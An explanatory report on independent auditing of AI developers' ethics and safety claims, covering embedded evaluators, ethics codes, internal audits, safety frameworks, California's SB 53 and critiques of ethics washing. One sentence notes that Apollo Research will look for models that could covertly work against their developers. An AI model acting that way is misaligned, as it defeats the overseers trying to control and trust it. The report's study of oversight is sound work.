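# Who should audit the evaluators of AI systems, and the case for independent scrutiny of industry-made ethics

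## Who makes ethics and safety claims about AI, and who checks them

Developers, the companies that build AI models and systems, also make most of the public claims about how their products behave. Some are ethics claims, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women alike or that a product respects its users' privacy. Others are safety claims, such as that a model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen or will not act against its operators' instructions. Developers publish these claims in ethics codes (lists of principles), safety frameworks (policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if a test goes badly) and system cards (reports that accompany new models). Their own staff have also done much of the checking. AI auditing is the attempt to have the claims checked by people with some independence from those who built the system, but how much independence is enough remains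 in dispute.

By late 2026 the largest developers had accepted that outsiders should do some of this work. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised in a voluntary White House Accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that there is no deadline for those auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the signatories left open who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the signatories did leave these questions open. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*,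 reported in September that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails.

The description of the auditor's job has changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that in the September text, the developers agreed to bring in an independent "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls work. In December, the White House described the task as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Inspecting a company's controls, testing a model and monitoring a model month after month are three different jobs.

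### A claim and the people who check it

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and selects applicants to interview, and claims that it treats women fairly. To test the claim, an evaluator runs 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women through the software. It selects 500 of the men and 420 of the women, so the women's selection rate is 84 per cent of the men's. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's as a sign of possible discrimination. The software passes, and the company announces the result.

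An auditor now checks the evaluator. She learns that the company supplied the 2,000 applications and that most came from recent graduates. She also asks whether the evaluator ran other tests and left them out. Then she repeats the test on applications that real employers received last year, and the software picks 50 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women. The ratio is 76 per cent, so the claim fails. The evaluator's arithmetic was correct, but the sample was unrepresentative. This checking has no natural end, because somebody can always ask who chose the auditor and what she left out.

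An evaluation is a test of what an AI system does or can do. An audit is a check of a system, a claim or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. The figure of 420 women in 1,000 is a measurement, and it becomes a pass or a failure only when compared with a criterion such as the four-fifths rule. In practice the two activities can overlap, and the evaluator in the example had already begun to audit the software by comparing the result with the rule. Criteria range from precise to vague. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, put the four-fifths rule at the precise end and a set of named AI principles at the vague end.

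Researchers define "audit" differently. Birhane and colleagues count a study as an audit only if it examines a specific, identified target, aims to hold somebody to account, and is done by people operationally separate from the engineers, which excludes abstract papers on fairness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits of the companies with the most capable models, covering an organisation's records, activities and technologies as well as its claims. It uses "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true and "evaluation" for any measurement of a system or of the organisation that runs it. For the hiring software, this broader audit would also examine who inside the company saw the bad numbers and what they did next.

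Safety claims pass through the same chain. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR called the result an independent external evaluation. In the same post it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an auditor of METR would still want to know whether the reviewers asked for changes, and which ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. This gives outside evaluators the job of testing the developer's claims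 but leaves open who should check the evaluators' own work.

### Internal, contracted and uninvited audits

The most useful way to sort auditors is by their relation to the company under examination.

In an internal audit, the developer's own staff examine the system. They see the most and are best placed to get faults fixed, but the public seldom learns what they find. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a field scan of people and organisations involved in algorithm auditing, cites Amazon as an exception. In 2018, news broke that the company had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

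A contracted audit is done by outsiders who have an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid. Wilson and Mislove audited pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, by examining its code and testing its performance on deliberately biased data. They published their full methods and results at an academic conference. Other researchers then objected in an open letter that pymetrics was marketing the study as a "third-party audit", although the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, hired the consultancy ORCAA. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and of keeping the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. In both cases the complaints concerned what the companies did with the audits afterwards, and neither episode shows that the auditors made errors in their analysis.

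Outsiders conduct uninvited audits without any agreement with the developer. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed scores that the company Northpointe sold to predict which defendants would reoffend, and found that the scores falsely flagged Black defendants at higher rates than white ones. Northpointe had no say over the method or the publication. But Birhane and colleagues note that uninvited auditors struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation and are open to retaliation from the company.

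Regulators fit the scheme awkwardly. A government inspector with legal powers needs no contract and yet can see what a journalist cannot.

### What "third-party" means

Auditors in other industries classify these relations as first-, second- and third-party audits, but the terms have no consistent meaning in AI. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reserves "third-party" for people with no contractual relationship to the target and calls contractors "second-party". By that definition, the objection to pymetrics' marketing is correct. Brundage and colleagues apply "third-party" to independent private auditors who see confidential material by agreement with the developer. For them, independence comes from safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

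The paper's argument for the looser usage is that an auditor who sees only the public product can miss most of what matters, and the developer will not open its systems to anyone without a contract. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and they also have an interest in this usage, because their organisations signed agreements with OpenAI ten months later.

The stricter usage is also poorly sourced. The field scan credits it to Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, but they report a different convention. Under that convention, a second-party auditor is a contractual counterparty, such as a government department checking software it is buying, while a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit. Their example of a third-party auditor is the nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its effect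 on human rights in Myanmar. The work of journalists and academics does not count as auditing under this convention, though Raji and colleagues consider it important. They separately divide oversight into "internal" and "external" according to whether there is a contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead calls the hired outsider the "external" auditor.

| Work | Outsider with an agreement | Outsider without one |
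|---|---|---|
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | second-party | third-party |
| Raji and colleagues | third-party if engaged for the audit, but "internal" | external, and by convention not an audit |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | external | third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | external |
| Brundage and colleagues | third-party | third-party, but without the access a frontier audit needs |

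Both "third-party" and "external" appear in both columns. Descriptions of the law are inconsistent too. In 2021 New York City passed a rule requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The field scan describes these as mandatory third-party audits, while Raji and colleagues cite the rule as an example of policymakers' attachment to internal audits. A reader told that a tool passed a "third-party audit" therefore cannot tell whether the company paid the auditor.

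From here on, this report uses "internal", "contracted" and "uninvited" instead of first-, second- and third-party, except where a source's own wording matters. These terms indicate only who had an agreement with whom, so a contracted auditor may be more or less independent. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer by agreement, with access to its internal systems and staff. They are therefore contracted auditors here, and second-party auditors under the field scan's definition, even when companies call them third parties.

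### From ethics codes to embedded evaluators

The disagreement over terms probably comes partly from the different origins of auditing methods. People who audit online platforms took their method from social scientists, who had long tested for discrimination by, for example, sending employers, without asking them first, job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Internal auditors, as Birhane and colleagues observe, borrowed from finance, aerospace and medical devices, where companies know about audits in advance.

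Uninvited audits led the field from about 2016 to 2022. Many academics began conducting them after ProPublica's study. Birhane and colleagues found 341 audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in the proceedings of computing and related conferences, without searching general science journals or the social sciences. During part of the same period, developers were writing ethics codes. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, and by the end of 2019 dozens of companies, governments and professional bodies had issued their own.

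Critical technology scholars study technology in terms of power, institutions and interests, and ask who gains from a given idea of ethics. They distrusted AI ethics codes, and many called them ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible or to head off regulation without changing conduct.

Safety frameworks followed in 2023, when Anthropic and then OpenAI published policies tying the release of new models to tests for dangerous capabilities. Under these policies, the models to be checked are not yet public. ProPublica could compare Northpointe's scores with what defendants later did, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model in the same way. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to keep some dangerous systems for internal use.

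AI developers have responded to the question of who checks them by embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September 2026. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its own embedded evaluators and told NPR that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

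The subject of the audits has changed along with the auditors. The uninvited audits of the 2010s were largely about discrimination. In September 2026, Miranda Bogen, who led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and now directs a governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-wrote a paper noting that industry proposals for outside checks mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The assignments announced so far fit this pattern. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will look for models that could covertly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. At Anthropic, the nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Neither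 OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced an embedded evaluator to check for discrimination.

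## How AI developers regulate themselves: codes, ethics boards and their own tests

The public therefore depends mostly on developers' own efforts to address discrimination. If a developer has let in no outside evaluators, the public depends on that company for safety too. This is self-regulation, in which a company writes and applies its own rules and can change them without asking anyone. Developers have regulated themselves by publishing ethics codes, appointing ethics boards and ethics staff, and testing their own systems.

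### What the codes agree on

A company's executives decide what goes into its ethics code, and they can later remove any part of it. Google's first list of AI principles, from June 2018, ruled out work on weapons. In February 2025 Google published a new list without that exclusion.

Most codes are vaguer than Google's first list. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents that set out principles for AI. Companies issued 19 of them, government agencies issued 18, and the rest came from universities, nonprofits, professional bodies and others. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

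The documents agree less than they first appear to. Those that called for transparency differed on whether developers should disclose source code, how they use data, the limits of the system or the money invested in it. The main proposals for audits came from data protection authorities and nonprofits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. A company could therefore endorse transparency, the most common principle, without agreeing to outside audits.

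Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines and counted an issue only if the text really discussed it. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 guidelines, and accountability in 17. Twelve covered human oversight or auditing, four covered certifying AI products, and three covered protecting whistleblowers. None discussed industry funding of university research. Industry guidelines covered 9.1 issues on average, compared with 10.8 for those from scientists. Hagendorff noted that the most common issues were those engineers can most easily express mathematically. He excluded documents not written in English and all but a few famous company policies, so his counts describe the best-known guidelines rather than the typical company code.

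He thought it reasonable for the guidelines to ignore artificial general intelligence because he considered it purely speculative, but this judgement has dated. Three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI were writing policies about what to do if their models became dangerously capable.

### An experiment with a code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, affects what software engineers say they would do. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. Roughly half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The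 others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. All participants then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 scenarios.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario between those who had seen the code and those who had not, among students or professionals. In one scenario, developers can copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who had not, which is 84 per cent of each group. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during inspections. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write the test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who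 had not.

Hagendorff cites this experiment as evidence that codes have almost no effect, but that conclusion is too strong. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Both groups had also heard that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general assurance. The fictional company did not enforce the code or penalize anyone for breaking it. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect. In NC State (2018), the university's announcement of the result, Murphy-Hill still called it admirable to keep the code up to date. The experiment does undermine the hope that publishing a code is enough by itself.

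The researchers did find one factor linked to the students' choices, which was whether they mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards about news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned it had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not choose who knew about Volkswagen, so some other trait of those students may explain the difference.

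### Google's council and its ethics researchers

In late March 2019, nine months after publishing its principles, Google appointed eight people to an outside council that would help guide its use of AI in products. Google would also have decided what to do with their advice. According to the Press Herald, Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, turned down his seat within days. More than 2,400 Google employees then signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past remarks they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

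Some observers had already dismissed the council as publicity. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its military work, distrusted any board whose suggestions a company may ignore. Joanna Bryson, a computing professor at the University of Bath who had intended to stay on the council, did not think it was for show. She argued that companies like Google have a practical reason to take such work seriously, since they may need to prove later that they tried to build their products properly. Google's willingness to follow the council's advice was never tested, because the dispute was over the council's membership, which Google had decided alone.

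Google's employees had more influence than the council did. They forced it to close, and had earlier pushed the company into dropping a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI.

Google also employed researchers to study the ethics of AI, including a team led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff, saying it ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and in December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. She maintains that the company fired her. Mitchell publicly criticised Google's conduct, and in February 2021 the company fired her too, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence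 of how Google had treated Gebru.

The two sides still disagree about why the women had to leave. On either account, Google's managers made the final decision on whether research critical of a Google technology could appear under Google's name.

### What ethics staff run into

Few companies have had a public rupture like Google's, so interviews with ethics staff give a better idea of their ordinary work. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) spoke to 17 people who were responsible for ethics at established technology companies or had made it their personal mission there. Nearly all of them cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Interviewees disagreed about where their job belonged in the hierarchy and whether it was closer to law, product design or social responsibility. In practice,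 they tended to take on work that the organisation was not yet doing but could do without much upheaval. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the industry's older commitments, such as faith in markets and technical solutions, could absorb its commitment to ethics.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, and describes more mundane obstacles. Product teams usually welcomed the ethics staff but then ran out of time, because managers had already set the launch date. Ethics staff could seldom order a change or delay a launch. Measurement was another problem. Companies reward employees for measurable results such as revenue or monthly users, and one intern was told to show that a harmful feature would cost more money than fixing it would. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Engineers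 who received a tool for measuring fairness across groups would ask whether they had to score 80 per cent or 85, and often nobody could tell them.

Reorganisations also damaged ethics work, because it depended on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Some ethics staff avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered instead to help make a better product. Several said the work went well when they joined at the design stage and could still shape the project. But teams often consulted them only after training a model, shortly before releasing it.

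One director, who did not work on ethics, told the interviewer he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

People who raised objections did so at personal risk. One man left his job because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong near a launch, and he saw no protection for whistleblowers. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Gebru. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample may well lack some of those with the most to tell. The interviews show more than ethics washing, since ethics staff did get products changed, though their success depended largely on which product manager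 they dealt with.

### The internal audit, step by step

A fixed procedure can reduce how much ethics work depends on personalities. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an internal audit that a dedicated team of employees would carry out before a product's launch. The paper dates from January 2020, when Gebru and Mitchell, two of its nine authors, were still at Google. Eight of the nine worked there. The paper illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy that has published five AI principles and has two clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when people smile, and the other wants software that screens families for the risk of child abuse.

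The audit begins with scoping, when the auditors hardly examine the system. They ask what the product is for, whom it will affect and which of the company's principles apply, and they write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. A faulty smile detector would mostly annoy or exclude customers, whereas a faulty abuse detector could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors list everyone involved in building the product, interview them, and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a design could fail. For the photo booth, this identifies customers whose smiles the software may miss, such as some autistic people and people from cultures where a straight face is customary in formal photographs.

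In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that the engineers should have produced. These include a model card, which describes how a model performs and what it is for, and a datasheet, which describes the data and its intended use. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that more than three-quarters of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors can make the team write them.

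The auditors then test the system with inputs designed to make it fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on how to fix the problems. The photo booth can go ahead with more varied training data and a trigger that customers have to switch on, but the child-abuse project may have to stop.

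Raji and colleagues acknowledge the weak points of their procedure. Internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit and report mainly to colleagues, and without care the audit could turn into reputation management. The procedure starts only after a company decides that a product needs an audit. Raji and colleagues also could not say how equal the error rates between groups must be for a product to pass, which is the question the engineers in Ali's interviews kept asking. Because both clients are imaginary, the paper contains no evidence that companies following the procedure release fairer products.

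### Safety frameworks and system cards

Safety frameworks apply similar thinking to much larger dangers. The developer sets a threshold in advance for each capability it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into "AI safety levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

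The developer sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and interprets the results. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes commercial sense, and perhaps there is even a safety argument for it, since a cautious company that falls behind has less influence, but it makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on how its least careful rival behaves.

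At the end of this process, the public usually sees a system card, a document that grew out of the model card proposed by Mitchell, Gebru, Raji and others. A system card for a leading model can run to hundreds of pages and covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and sometimes the findings of outside testers. The developer decides what goes in and whether to write one at all. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

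### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to protect their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and to report publicly on what their models can do. The White House set up no mechanism to check whether the companies kept these promises.

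In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote them. Only Google and Inflection met the test for giving trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Half the companies scored zero on inviting outsiders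 to report flaws.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. Only the lower one fits the other figures. The remaining five companies each scored two-thirds or less, so the average cannot be more than about 21 per cent.

These numbers measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no such products. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.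 Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the promise was too vague to support a stricter test. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report what they changed as a result. Without such reports, nobody can tell which of these steps the companies would have taken anyway.

It was also unclear how long the promises would last. After the November 2024 presidential election, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep them. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia plainly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and IBM argued against mandatory third-party audits in its reply. The White House Accord of 2026 is also voluntary.

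### California makes the promise binding

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which had previously been voluntary. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

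According to the National Law Review, the law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million women would not count.

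SB 53 leaves developers considerable freedom. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described its requirements as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. A developer has to cover certain topics but decides how strict its thresholds are, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. The law does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. Amendments listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also limited the frameworks to large developers, simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the bill covers.

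Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, but those reports are exempt from California's public records act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Officials may therefore learn things that journalists and researchers cannot obtain through records requests. The firm also notes that SB 53 gives whistleblowers some protection, a subject that only three of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed had raised.

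A year on, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examined the choices California faces in putting SB 53 into practice. It starts from the premise that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get some power to check. The title phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Cuéllar also helped to write the 2026 review and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the review, has moved to OpenAI.

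Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. They also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Most of these proposals concern verifying companies' claims, and the state has made less progress on that than on trusting them. Americans for Responsible Innovation went further in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that transparency alone is not enough. Singer and colleagues might not disagree, since they don't think SB 53 should be the last word either. SB 53 fixes one weakness of the 2023 pledges, because a company can no longer quietly drop its framework, but it does much less about what the framework contains.

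### The case for leaving it to insiders

Self-regulation has a poor record so far, but its defenders have good arguments, the most obvious of which is that insiders have more access. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors usually have only a system's outputs to work with, while a company's own auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions of the model and question the engineers who made them. An insider can find out that a team chose a data set because it was free, or that somebody raised a concern and later dropped it. Outsiders who work by contract can get some of this access, but only as much as the company grants.

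Outside audits tend to happen after release, when the product may already have hurt people. Internal reviewers can step in while a design is still easy to change, which is when the ethics staff in Ali's study had their best results. These reviewers can also recommend changes to how a company develops all its products, while an outsider may see only one. Even supporters of regulation, such as Singer and colleagues, accept that expertise on the newest models is concentrated in the companies that build them.

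Internal audits have some encouraging precedents in other industries. Aerospace, pharmaceutical and food companies have long used them to control risk, and Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. But regulators also oversee those industries, and the same paper describes internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened despite both internal audits and regulation.

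Internal reviews do sometimes stop a product. According to Reuters, Amazon began building hiring software in 2014 and trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the software was marking down applications that contained the word "women's". Engineers corrected for that word and others, but they could not be sure that the software would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. An outsider testing the finished product might have detected the bias, but probably not before employers had used it on real applicants.

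It is hard to know how typical this was. A company that cancels a product after an internal review has little reason to announce it, so there may be many more such cases, and one that overrules its reviewers has even less reason to say so. The public heard about Amazon's software only because people who knew about it spoke anonymously to a reporter, more than a year after the project ended.

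## Why critical scholars distrust ethics written by industry

Critical technology scholars argued, mostly between 2018 and 2022, that companies were using the language of ethics to hold on to decisions that ought to belong to legislators, courts or the people affected. This complaint is broader than the concern that a company can mislead the public, without saying anything false, by publicising its successes and keeping quiet about its failures. Commentators tend to call all of this "ethics washing", but the scholars' arguments start from different premises, and only some of them lead to a call for audits.

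### Ethics in place of law

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation. From “ethics-washing” to ethics-shopping?*, Wagner (2018) starts from the observation that almost everyone wants something done about new technology, but few people agree on what. Ethics then suits governments, which can look active without passing a law, and companies, which can make promises that no court will enforce.

Wagner found examples in both industry and government. At a conference, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for DeepMind's scandal over the unlawful sharing of 1.6 million people's health data. The European Commission was drafting AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not put the Charter into effect instead, since victims cannot go to court over a breach of voluntary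 guidelines. The Commission had also threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Wagner concluded that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before anyone made them binding.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, accused the industry of deliberately using ethics to avoid legal restrictions in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame wrote that a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost the industry little, or restrict and even ban it. Companies tend to accept voluntary principles and mild rules and to oppose restrictions. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for laws that would require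 tests for bias. Some large companies may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford compliance staff more easily than smaller rivals can.

Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a group that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded that courts should not adopt these algorithms, but the draft listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. After criticism, the staff added that many experts think nobody should be detained on a risk score alone without a hearing. Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, complained privately that the Partnership watered down what the lab tried to say, but the lab remained a member.

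Ochigame acknowledges that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold bail algorithms, which weakens this as evidence of corporate self-interest. The staff may simply have believed that better data could improve a flawed tool. Green (2021) reports in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that some readers thought Ochigame's article oversimplified the story and overlooked the scholars and activists who use ethics to expose harm. Others, including the scholar Safiya Noble, agreed with it entirely.

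The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, four of whom were ethicists. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was responsible for drafting "red lines" that no AI application should cross. According to Green, industry representatives who wanted a more positive vision removed the red lines.

The EU later passed its AI Act, which bans some AI systems outright and requires checks on others before sale. Ethics guidelines did not prevent legislation, and nobody can say how long, if at all, they delayed it. Wagner wanted to keep ethical frameworks, but he set six minimum conditions for taking one seriously. The organization behind it should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent external oversight, explain its decisions, justify its choice of values, keep ethics from replacing human rights, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the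 law. The title of his later paper with Sylvie Delacroix, *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (2021), describes the relationship he wanted.

### How to build, but seldom whether

A code can also shape a debate by what it omits. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) examined seven public statements of values issued between December 2015 and May 2018. The sources included OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and the ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment. The researchers used frame analysis, which identifies the problems and solutions a text presents as common sense and those it leaves out. One researcher labelled the statements, and the other two reviewed the themes and looked for exceptions.

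The statements broadly assumed that AI was inevitable, that experts should oversee it, and that the ethical response was to build it better. Greene and colleagues found little suggestion in them that anyone might limit the technology. When research showed that facial recognition had trouble recognising people of colour, especially Black people, Microsoft set out to improve the accuracy of its system across skin tones. The technologist Nabil Hassein asked instead whose interests a system that reliably identified Black people would serve. A company can satisfy a code that demands equal accuracy without addressing that question.

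Seven statements are a small sample, and industry did not write all of them. Human rights groups helped draft the Toronto Declaration, which relies on human rights law and calls for including marginalised groups in AI development. Companies also sometimes rule out building something, as Google did with weapons between 2018 and 2025. Perhaps the critics should say that a company can make such a decision but can also reverse it whenever it likes.

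### Taking over the critics' words

Green, who is not the Greene of the frame analysis, describes a subtler process called co-optation, in which an institution adopts parts of what its critics say, and often wins some of them over, without meeting their demands or giving them any power to decide. He thinks technology ethics is especially vulnerable to this for two reasons. The critics are a mixed group, so those willing to work with companies gain money and influence. Their demands also concern products, so a company can offer a technical fix without changing its business model.

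Green draws a parallel with a conference of biologists at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, when the public was demanding more say over genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and presented what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could judge. He sees companies doing the same when they treat an argument about policing as an argument about error rates.

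He also gives examples of companies whose conduct did not match their words. Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms, then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Google told researchers writing on sensitive topics to take care to strike a positive tone.

Accusations of co-optation are hard to disprove, because a company that ignores its critics can be called indifferent and one that listens can be accused of co-opting them. System cards grew out of the work of critics such as Mitchell and Gebru, and outsiders learn things from the cards that they would not otherwise know, so it would be odd to call them a pure loss. Green's definition at least suggests a test, which is whether the critics gained any power over decisions. System cards fail it because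 the developer decides what goes in them and how to act on the contents.

### When the company is the final judge

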